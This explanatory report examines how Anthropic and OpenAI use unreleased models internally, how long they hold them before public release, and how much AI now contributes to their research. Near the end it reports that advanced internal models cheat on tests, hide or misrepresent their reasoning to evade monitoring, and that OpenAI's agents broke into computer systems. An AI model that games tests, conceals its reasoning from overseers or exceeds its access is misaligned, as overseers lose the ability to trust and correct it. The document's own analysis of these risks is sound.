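# How AI developers use unreleased models in their own research, and what this does to the speed of AI self-improvement

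## What happens to a model between training and public release?

Developers of large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use their own models to write code and to run and analyse experiments. Some of this work goes into building the next model. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Staff usually get a new model weeks or months before the public does, which affects the speed of this process because an improvement can start contributing to research before anyone outside the company knows about it. Outsiders mostly see release dates, which come near the end of a model's development.

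### Training and checkpoints

A large language model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called its weights. Training sets these weights in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts an enormous body of text piece by piece, and the training software adjusts the weights to give the correct next piece a higher probability. The error measure, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct piece. Perplexity expresses the loss in a more readable form. A model that always gave the correct piece a one in twenty chance would have a perplexity of 20. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text, and says it can be used to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining.

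The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Loss does not depend on this stage, so a model can have an excellent loss figure before it is much use to a programmer. "Post-training" is the broader term for everything that follows pretraining.

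Training a large model takes a long time, so developers save its weights at intervals to guard against hardware failures and to test the model's progress. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, or a "snapshot" in Anthropic's documents. A developer can also post-train one pretrained checkpoint in several ways to make different versions of the model. The *System Card* (2026), the report of test results that accompanies Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which the company used in some of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

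A product name covers a family of checkpoints, and customers normally get only one of them, so a published test result may come from a different checkpoint than the one they use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company evaluates several checkpoints during training, then bases its risk decisions on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The company ran that model's AI research tests on an earlier checkpoint that it judged representative of the final one.

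### From first checkpoint to release

Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic described in some detail the steps the model went through after training. It is also unusual in ways that help show which steps a developer can leave out.

The first people to use any model are the ones training it. Their early results for Mythos Preview suggested very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. It therefore added a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, before staff at large could use it. Anthropic had never taken this step before. The model passed, and an early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026.

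Outside testers also had the model before its release. They included METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own; Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress; and some government bodies. In one test of research ability, an early checkpoint worked on an unpublished machine-learning problem and rediscovered four of the five key insights. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. Anthropic's staff formed their view of the model over weeks of daily use, but the testers had time for only a limited number of experiments, and Anthropic treats their result as a lower bound.

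On 7 April Anthropic published the model's system card but did not put the model on general sale. It gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. The company had never before published a system card for a model without putting it on general sale.

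A more ordinary launch includes a preview for selected customers. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes the preview of Claude Opus 4.6, in which a small group of companies got pre-production models days before everyone else. The legal software company Harvey had experienced lawyers test the model, while engineers at Shopify used it in planning loops they had already built. Anthropic says the testers' verdicts "directly shape" the released version. If so, customer testing overlaps with the end of development. How much the model changes at this stage is hard to judge, because the piece is promotional and one of the Shopify engineers it quotes had no substantial feedback.

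A single model can also have more than one release. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released one underlying model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Anthropic said at the launch that customers with early access had again run their own tests on Fable 5.

The only unavoidable steps are training and the training team's use of checkpoints. A developer can skip the review before staff access, the outside testing and the customer preview, and it can let staff use a model while any of the later steps are still going on. With Opus 5, staff use was part of the assessment. Anthropic says its most significant reason for concluding that the model could not replace its researchers was its own extensive day-to-day use of the model in research and engineering.

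Public release is also optional. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months. The commentary argues that companies have less reason to sell models as the models get better at research, because competitors would get the same help. Mythos Preview only partly supports this argument. Anthropic held it back from general sale, but cited the danger of cyberattacks, not competition, as its reason.

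### Internal deployment and its three uses

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report published in April 2025 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. A system here means the model's weights together with what surrounds them, such as prompts and databases. This matters because staff may use the same weights as customers but with different safeguards and permissions. Read strictly, the definition stops applying once an outside tester gets access, even though nothing has changed for the staff. The sensible reading is that it covers staff use until the model is released to the public.

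Before releasing a model, its developer can use it for three different purposes. The first is testing, in which staff learn what the model can do and where it fails. The second is ordinary company work, such as drafting documents, answering support questions or fixing the billing software. The third is building the next model. Stix and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, for examples such as writing the software that trains and runs AI, helping to design chips, and generating and curating training data.

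Only using a model to build the next one creates a feedback loop. When a model writes training code or produces training data, its abilities directly affect how good its successor is and how soon it arrives, and the successor can then do the same work better. As a small example, Anthropic reports that the training data for Mythos Preview included synthetic data generated by other models. Testing, by contrast, may lead developers to correct the model being tested, but people make the corrections. Better billing software saves money, some of which may eventually pay for research, but that connection is weak and slow.

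In practice, the line between using AI for AI research and using it for other internal work is blurred, and the figures companies publish often cover both. Stix and colleagues report that AI systems generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Google writes code for many products besides AI models, so the figure mostly shows that internal deployment is widespread. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* more directly addresses AI research, describing AI systems as increasingly used to build their next versions and proposing to track how much of AI research and development AI performs.

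### Four terms for timing

The internal availability date is the first day most of a developer's staff can use a checkpoint. The release lag is the time from that date to the model's public release. The release cadence is the time between consecutive public releases. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the developer's best internal model and its best public model on a given day.

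This example uses a fictional developer with two new models, A and B, to show how the terms relate. The numbers in brackets are scores on a general index of ability.

| Date | Event | Best internal model | Best public model | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Most staff get A | A (150) | Older model (146) | 4 points |
| 1 May | Public release of A | A (150) | A (150) | 0 |
| 1 June | Most staff get B | B (155) | A (150) | 5 points |
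| 1 September | Public release of B | B (155) | B (155) | 0 |

Model A has a release lag of two months, and model B has a lag of three. The release cadence is four months, although staff received the two models only three months apart. The capability gap jumps when staff get a better model and falls when the public gets it, so a figure for the gap means little without a date. A long lag doesn't imply a large gap, since a company may hold a model for months that is barely better than the one it sells. None of the four terms measures the effective cycle time, which is how long researchers take to turn one improved model into the next.

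Real cases are messier, mainly because a model has many checkpoints, each with its own internal availability date. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, but most of the published evaluations describe the final checkpoint. The lag before release is longer when counted from the first version staff could use than from the version that shipped. The earlier date is the relevant one for determining when a model could begin to help with research, if the early version was already good enough to be useful.

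Many of the dates when developers began using their models internally are not public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of the code contributed per person in each quarter. The chart marks both internal access to Mythos Preview and its release, but only the release of each earlier model.

### The index behind the capability gap

The scores in the invented timeline imitate the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presented a way round this, which was to combine nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model so that trends remain visible over longer periods. The method, item response theory, comes from the scoring of human exams. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark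 a difficulty D and a slope a, and it predicts the score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known results at once, so a model needs scores on only some of the benchmarks.

The scale has no natural unit because the equation depends only on the difference between C and D, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore chooses the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale was based on the freezing and boiling points of water. A point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of correct answers. On a benchmark of difficulty 150, a rise in capability from 150 to 160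 takes the score from 50% to 73% if the slope is 0.1, and to 95% if it is 0.3. But ten points should represent about the same advance anywhere on the scale, so a steeper rise over time means faster progress. When the index came out, five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.

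The AECI, Anthropic's version, applies the same method to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few tests link the internal and external results, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores directly with the public ones. Each new fit also shifts the old scores slightly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's progress using the AECI, as Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains.

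The scale has limited precision, especially at the top, where few benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the models. Anthropic put Opus 5 at 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 at 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), and called the two statistically indistinguishable. With intervals that wide, a five-point gap like the one in the invented timeline would be hard to distinguish from no gap. If Epoch AI's rough conversion applies to Anthropic's scale, a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can do could go undetected.

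## How long do developers have a model before the public does?

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and for fifteen weeks before the general public could use a comparable model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for developers' safety teams by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use as normal at the leading companies. More exact figures are scarce because companies often publish the date they released a model but not the date they began using it internally.

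Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to more capable models than the public did, by an average of about 5 AECI points. At the recent pace of progress, that is a lead of about two months.

### Documented cases

Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. Anthropic's staff got it on 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it 42 days later, on 7 April. Other customers had to wait until 9 June, 105 days after the staff, for a later model, Claude Fable 5. The 105-day gap is the better measure of how long people outside Anthropic and its partners waited to do research with a model this good. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which generally did better than an early Mythos Preview checkpoint when METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks.

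For the next two Mythos models, the earliest firm dates are for access by METR, an outside tester. Before the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before that model's release on 9 November. A better model than Mythos 5.1 therefore existed for at least 47 of the 69 days between the two releases. Staff probably had both models before METR did, so the true lags are probably longer.

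METR's November assessment of Anthropic also covered unreleased models, identified only by number. A few days later, METR disclosed that "Model 3 Early" was the Mythos 5.2 checkpoint it had tested. Model 4 is the latest model in the period covered by Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Most of Anthropic's staff could use Model 4 by late September, and it was still internal when METR published its assessment on 5 November.

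Much less evidence is available for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was public by early November, when the LessWrong user dprkay mentioned it as a new release in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). Without the date OpenAI's staff got the model, the lag can't be calculated.

| Model | Earliest known access | Release | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (staff, early version) | 7 April 2026 (selected partners only) | 6 weeks | Anthropic; Maheshwari and colleagues |
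| Claude Mythos Preview, counted to the release of Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 (staff, early version) | 9 June 2026 (general public) | 15 weeks | Anthropic; METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mid-August 2026 at the latest (METR, through the API) | 1 September 2026 | At least 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, tested as Model 3 Early | 23 September 2026 at the latest (METR, through the API) | 9 November 2026 | At least 47 days | METR |
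| Model 4 | Late September 2026 (most staff) | Still internal on 5 November 2026 | At least 5 weeks | Brinton; METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | By early November 2026 (general public) | Unknown | dprkay |

Lags appear longer for older models, mainly because the available dates are for training. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not make clear which one he meant. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine if he meant the October one.

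Most staff would have started using these models only after post-training, on dates that neither company gave, so none of these intervals measures how long staff had a model before its release. Comparing GPT-4's seven months with Mythos Preview's six weeks therefore can't show that companies now release models far sooner after staff get them.

### The gap in capability

Brinton estimated how much better the internal models were, which a lag in weeks doesn't show, from a chart in METR's assessment that plots the AECI scores of Anthropic's public and internal models. The chart dates each internal checkpoint by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The daily difference between internal and publicly available capability averaged about 5 points from the arrival of the early Mythos Preview in late February to that of Model 4 in late September.

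The result depends somewhat on what counts as publicly available. Anthropic rolled back Fable for part of this period, which left the public with weaker models. Accounting for this raises the average to 5.4 points. Brinton also gives a variant of 4.5.

If Epoch AI's rough conversion holds for Anthropic's scale, a 5-point difference corresponds to about one doubling in the length of the software tasks a model can complete. METR also had evidence of a gap that didn't depend on the AECI. In September it judged the Mythos 5.2 checkpoint "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" (tasks whose results can be checked), based mainly on a contest in training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

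The seven-month average comes from a small number of models, so an error in one model's score affects every day on which that model was the best available. The wide intervals make such an error quite possible.

The gap also varies widely around its average. On an earlier Anthropic chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161. If the early version of Mythos Preview was as good as the one Anthropic announced, the gap was about 8 points on the day staff got it. Claude Opus 4.7 then narrowed the gap to nearly 5 points, based on Anthropic's placing Opus 4.7 about 1 point above its earlier trend line and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the same line.

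Much smaller gaps appear later in the year. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and Model 3 Early have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay took each pair to be different checkpoints of one pretrained model, which would mean that staff had a somewhat better version of what customers were getting. Anthropic may instead have given its staff the next model at about the time it released the previous one. METR later said that Model 3 Early was a version of Mythos 5.2, which fits either explanation. Both gaps were measured on the day of a public release, when the gap is usually smallest, so they don't contradict Brinton's average.

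Brinton's figure probably understates how far ahead the best-equipped researchers were. Brinton counts a checkpoint only after most employees can use it, but the team that trains a model has it earlier. Some versions may never reach most employees.

### From points to months

Dividing the gap by the yearly rate of progress converts it into time:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

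This holds on average even though models arrive in jumps. If the public gets every model exactly two months after the staff do, the gap over a long enough period averages two months' worth of progress.

Choosing the rate is harder. Anthropic fitted a line to its models up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and found a gain of 15.5 points a year. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities have recently advanced about 1.9 times as fast as before. Multiplying the two gives about 29.5 points a year.

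| Average gap | At 15.5 points a year | At 29.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 5 points | 3.9 months | 2.0 months |
| 5.4 points | 4.2 months | 2.2 months |

The faster rate is the right one for estimating how long the public waited, because models were improving at that rate while the gap built up. At that rate, the 5-point gap is a lead of two months. At the older, slower rate, the same advance would have taken four months. Either figure is a fair description of the gap if it is clear which rate it assumes.

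The baseline of 15.5 points a year is close to the earlier rate implied by METR's chart. dprkay puts the chart's recent trend at 29 points a year, and dividing this by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of 15.3. This agreement is limited support for the baseline, because both figures depend on Anthropic's scores for largely the same models. Anthropic has also published a lower baseline of 13.6 points a year, from a fit to eight models ending with Opus 4.6. Using it would raise the two estimates for a 5-point gap from 3.9 and 2.0 months to 4.4 and 2.3.

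The size of the acceleration matters more. METR's interval for it runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. With a baseline of 15.5 points a year, the 5-point gap would represent three months of progress at the low end of that interval and about five and a half weeks at the high end.

The dated cases are consistent with the two-month estimate, which falls between the six weeks that Anthropic's partners waited for Mythos Preview and the fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5. The public would take a little over six months to close an 8-point gap, like the one in February, at the old rate and about fourteen weeks at the new one, which is close to the actual wait for Fable 5. Some of this agreement is built in, because the Mythos models are among those that make the recent trend so steep. Still, an average lag of around two months seems about right for Anthropic in this period.

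### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

When models improve faster, staff get further ahead of the public even if the release delay stays the same. A two-month delay puts staff 2.6 points ahead when models improve by 15.5 points a year, and 4.9 points ahead when they improve by 29.5. If the rate doubled again to 59 points a year, the same delay would put staff nearly 10 points ahead, which is more than the gap that opened when they first got Mythos Preview.

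A company could shorten the lag before it releases a model and still move further ahead of the public if progress speeds up enough. If progress became twice as fast, the company would have to halve the lag to keep the gap the same. Better models may speed up some steps, such as writing software for a launch, but others take a roughly fixed amount of time. If an outside tester needs ten business days to examine a model, testing takes up a larger share of the time between models as they arrive more often.

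### What lengthens the lag and what shortens it

Safeguards are the best-documented cause of delay. Before an ordinary release, developers need classifiers, which are smaller models that detect and block dangerous requests, and monitors that track how people use the main model. A company's staff can start using the model before the company has tuned these safeguards for the public. The clearest example of delay is Mythos Preview, which was withheld from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks. According to *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, the only earlier model that a developer at first withheld entirely from public use was OpenAI's GPT-2, as a general precaution rather than in response to a specific danger.

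Preparing a model for release also takes a good deal of work unrelated to danger. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists user interfaces, secure deployment through outside cloud companies, communications and legal review. Customers also want abilities that researchers don't need. Patel's examples are making animated videos and designing PowerPoint slides, which take extra training and practice environments but don't help anyone build the next model.

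Serving cost is the price of the computing power needed to answer customers' requests. A large model may be affordable to run for a few thousand employees but far too expensive for millions of users. Chips that serve customers also can't run experiments at the same time. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. It also estimates that training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude take up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power. These are an investor's estimates, and they include staff use of models that are already public, so they don't measure the lag before public release. But they suggest that research and customers increasingly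 compete for the same chips.

Revenue and competition, however, push developers to release models sooner. An unreleased model brings in no subscriptions, and customers may leave if a rival releases something better first. Madison Mills reports in Axios (*AI employees sound alarm*, 24 November 2026) that researchers and other employees fear executives will put profits ahead of safety when deciding what to release.

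Competition can also lengthen the lag. A company that cares most about being first to build a much more capable system will want its engineers working on that instead of a product launch. It may also not want to sell its rivals a model that would speed up their research, as the AI Frontiers commentary argued in 2025. Whether competition shortens or lengthens the lag probably depends on the company's position. A company that is behind has little reason to hold a model back, because it needs customers and its rivals already have something better. The leader can wait more easily.

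A delay affects the lag only if it comes between staff access and public release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. That pushes back both dates and leaves the lag unchanged. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of its releases. Any such slowdown will lengthen the lag if staff can use the models in the meantime.

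### Will the public fall further behind?

In early 2025, forecasters discussed whether companies would keep their models internal for longer and longer. One view was that these periods had so far stayed flat or even shortened, though the evidence was weak and consisted mostly of training dates for models like GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On this view, the capability gap between internal and public models could still grow a lot without any change in the calendar lag, if AI sped up AI research. The 2026 figures fit this last point well because they show progress speeding up, but they include too few complete lags to tell whether the lags are getting longer.

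Patel expects both the delay and the gap to grow. He accepts the calculation above, that faster progress turns the same delay into a larger gap. He also thinks the delay will get longer, because the drawbacks of release are growing while its benefits to the leading company are shrinking. He wants companies to release a model publicly before they may use it to build its successor, partly because he thinks they will otherwise stop releasing anything close to their best.

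Some of the growing drawbacks of releasing a model are political. Patel thinks AI is probably a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. Each release could then put another group of people out of work, and companies may worry about how the public and the government will react. Using the same model only for research would attract much less attention. Patel also argues that a company will make more money in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of its current models, in which case work on launches would mostly distract from research.

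The weakest point in Patel's argument is how a company would pay for its research while withholding its models. Training runs are expensive, and customers provide some of the money. A company could do without this income only if it had enough cash or if investors trusted it to win. It would also have to be confident in its lead, because a competitor that kept selling good models could take its customers and spend the income on catching up. The argument is about the incentives of the leading company, and it seems much more persuasive when that company has a large lead than when several are close together. Rising costs also don't mean that a company will stop releasing models, since it could release weaker or more restricted versions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

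Safety concerns could keep models internal even if companies wanted to sell them. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Part of the problem is that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating. The sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which makes them harder to monitor.

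According to Mills, people in both companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some want to stop training new models altogether, while others think the problems are fixable. The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a large share of the staff or a worried minority. The existence of powerful unreleased models is easier to confirm. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

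Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. Brinton and Patel similarly argue that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for AI research. People who agree on this could still disagree about release. Some might hold off on using the model internally, while others might improve the safeguards until both internal use and public release are acceptable.

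If companies start keeping models internal permanently, the average release lag will become misleading. A model that is never released has no completed lag, so it isn't counted in the average. The average could stay at two months, or even fall, while staff use models the public will never get. The capability gap avoids this problem because it compares the best internal model with the best public one, whether or not the internal model is ever released.

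Mills also describes a middle course, in which companies keep their most capable models private but give outsiders some access through products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would benefit from a model they could not use freely, and it would be hard to say when the company had released it.

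## What do researchers use unreleased models for, and what limits that use?

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic use AI mostly to write code, fix technical problems and monitor experiments. People still make most decisions about what to research. Both companies published figures on this in September 2026, but most of the figures combine unreleased models with released ones.

Safety concerns can also limit how developers use unreleased models. In July and August, OpenAI cut back work on its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, after its agents broke into computer systems and early tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

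### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, running commands and checking the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, agents run for a total of 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human workday, often with several running at once. That is equivalent to about one agent running day and night for each researcher.

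OpenAI's figure measures how long agents run, not how much they produce, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as "more than three days of research output" per human day. An agent that works all night without making progress adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in that time. In *Astra for Coding*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes leaving the public version of Astra to build a new variant of the Python programming language. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), it had produced "absolutely nothing of value". By OpenAI's measure, that run would count as at least four agent-workdays. Ronacher had deliberately let the model manage its own work, so researchers who steer their agents probably waste less.

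OpenAI also published what its researchers' agents would cost at the prices customers pay. The median researcher used more than $600 a day of inference (running trained models), and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. Because the two differ nearly twelvefold, the average of 3.1 agent-workdays is a poor guide to a typical researcher's use. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. By June, OpenAI found, the heaviest 1% of Codex users across the whole company were already regularly running more than 60 agent-hours a day.

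In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. More computing power would have let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their tokens using Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI research:

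1. Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and tests, and manage the hardware.
5. Analyse experiments and models.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

Agent use grew in every category between January and August. In January, researchers used agents mostly to code for research and infrastructure. By August, use for technical help and monitoring runs had also grown notably. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal fraction of the tokens agents produced.

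Token counts probably exaggerate this contrast. A program can run to thousands of lines, while a decision to abandon a research direction fits in a sentence, so models could influence planning more than the share of tokens used for it suggests. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The best-documented change in researchers' daily work may be in how they get technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence is useful because it records what researchers did rather than how productive they felt.

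Some of the work improves the hardware that research runs on. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Codex with Astra has been helping to program OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. On selected parts of a language model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Such examples show the models at their best. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, so they are hard to generalise from.

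### How much of Anthropic's research AI does

In a report published on 17 September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Park (2026) adds in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, that AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

The categories come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL3, AI collaborates. At AL4, called "AI leads", it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

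IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its staff's work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal chat messages and other documents. It organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned automation levels.

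The obvious weakness is that the judge is also Claude. If it tends to give Claude too much credit in unclear cases, the share will be too high. Park says that to verify the result, outsiders would need a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a modest improvement on many tasks that were near the boundary between Claude collaborating and Claude leading. A task counts towards the total only once Claude leads it, and the index doesn't count improvements within a level.

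By August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff used most. From 13 to 20 July, safety research received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but 12% of the part used for AI-led work. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models, so these shares don't directly measure effort.

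Anthropic has also tested whether its models can make some of the smaller decisions in research. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company compared the next steps that models chose in research sessions with the steps people had chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, made the better choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. In a separate safety project, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents used 800 hours of computing and cost about $18,000.

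In both tests, the models worked on a problem that someone had already chosen. Anthropic thinks humans are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends, which fits the small share of planning in OpenAI's data.

### Which figures cover unreleased models?

OpenAI doesn't name the models behind its agent figures. The best clue is its chart of the median researcher's daily spending, which Willison (2026) describes. Spending stays at around $150 from June into July, then climbs steeply to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff got Astra in late July. If that's right, the mid-August figures include a lot of work by an unreleased model, because Astra didn't become generally available until early September. OpenAI's staff would also have had Astra about six weeks before its release, the same lead that Anthropic's staff had over its partners with Mythos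 Preview.

The chart doesn't show why spending rose, because spending at customer prices can rise when people switch to a more expensive model, even if they give it no more work. Spending also kept rising after 7 August, when OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments. Either researchers could still use Astra in those environments, or other models account for much of the rise.

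Anthropic's 26% figure covers work by Claude in general, not just unreleased models. Claude Fable 5 had been public since June, and METR was testing the unreleased Claude Mythos 5.1 by mid-August, so Anthropic's staff probably used both public and unreleased models that month.

| Figure | Period | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays, $600 and $7,000 a day | Mid-August 2026 | Unstated, probably both released and unreleased |
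| OpenAI: record experiments per active experimenter | August 2026 | Not tied to particular models |
| OpenAI: agent tokens by type of work | January to August 2026 | Unstated, probably both |
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of AI research | August 2026 | Claude in general, probably both |
| Anthropic: better next step 64% of the time | April 2026 | Mythos Preview, not available to the general public |

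### The claim that Astra moved plans forward by six months

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before it became generally available, in a 5 September post quoted by Liberty. Productivity had jumped so much, Sottiaux wrote, that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months and would ship the work at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

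Sottiaux was well placed to know, but also had an interest in telling the story. The post appeared just as OpenAI was starting to sell Astra, and a model that transforms its maker's own work is attractive to buyers. OpenAI has used its research figures in a similar way, repeating the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about what businesses can now do with AI.

Outsiders can check only part of the claim. Dong reports in *“重置之神”Tibo* that OpenAI did launch more than 20 products at DevDay. But Sottiaux's post didn't name the plans that had moved, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these products it had meant for 2027. OpenAI may also have moved them forward by adding staff or postponing other work. "Six months" seems to be a loose figure too, since an autumn conference is more like eight or nine months before the middle of the next year. An early product launch also doesn't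 show that the research finished early.

Staff are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) concluded that the survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size and the wording, and it cited earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

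The same caution applies to a poll of 130 Anthropic staff in March 2026, reported by VibeCodeHQ. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the company's most capable model. Staff had been using Mythos Preview since late February, so they were probably estimating the value of an unreleased model.

Sottiaux's statement is good evidence that OpenAI's staff found Astra very useful before its release, but much weaker evidence that the benefit was worth six months.

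### Where agents still need people

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Directing it still takes considerable human effort. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge agents' performance on tasks from researchers. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

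Those hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task. Kahn's article treats them as the time the agents took, which would be a quite different result. The figure also counts interventions without measuring their size, so a one-line correction may count the same as a complete rescue.

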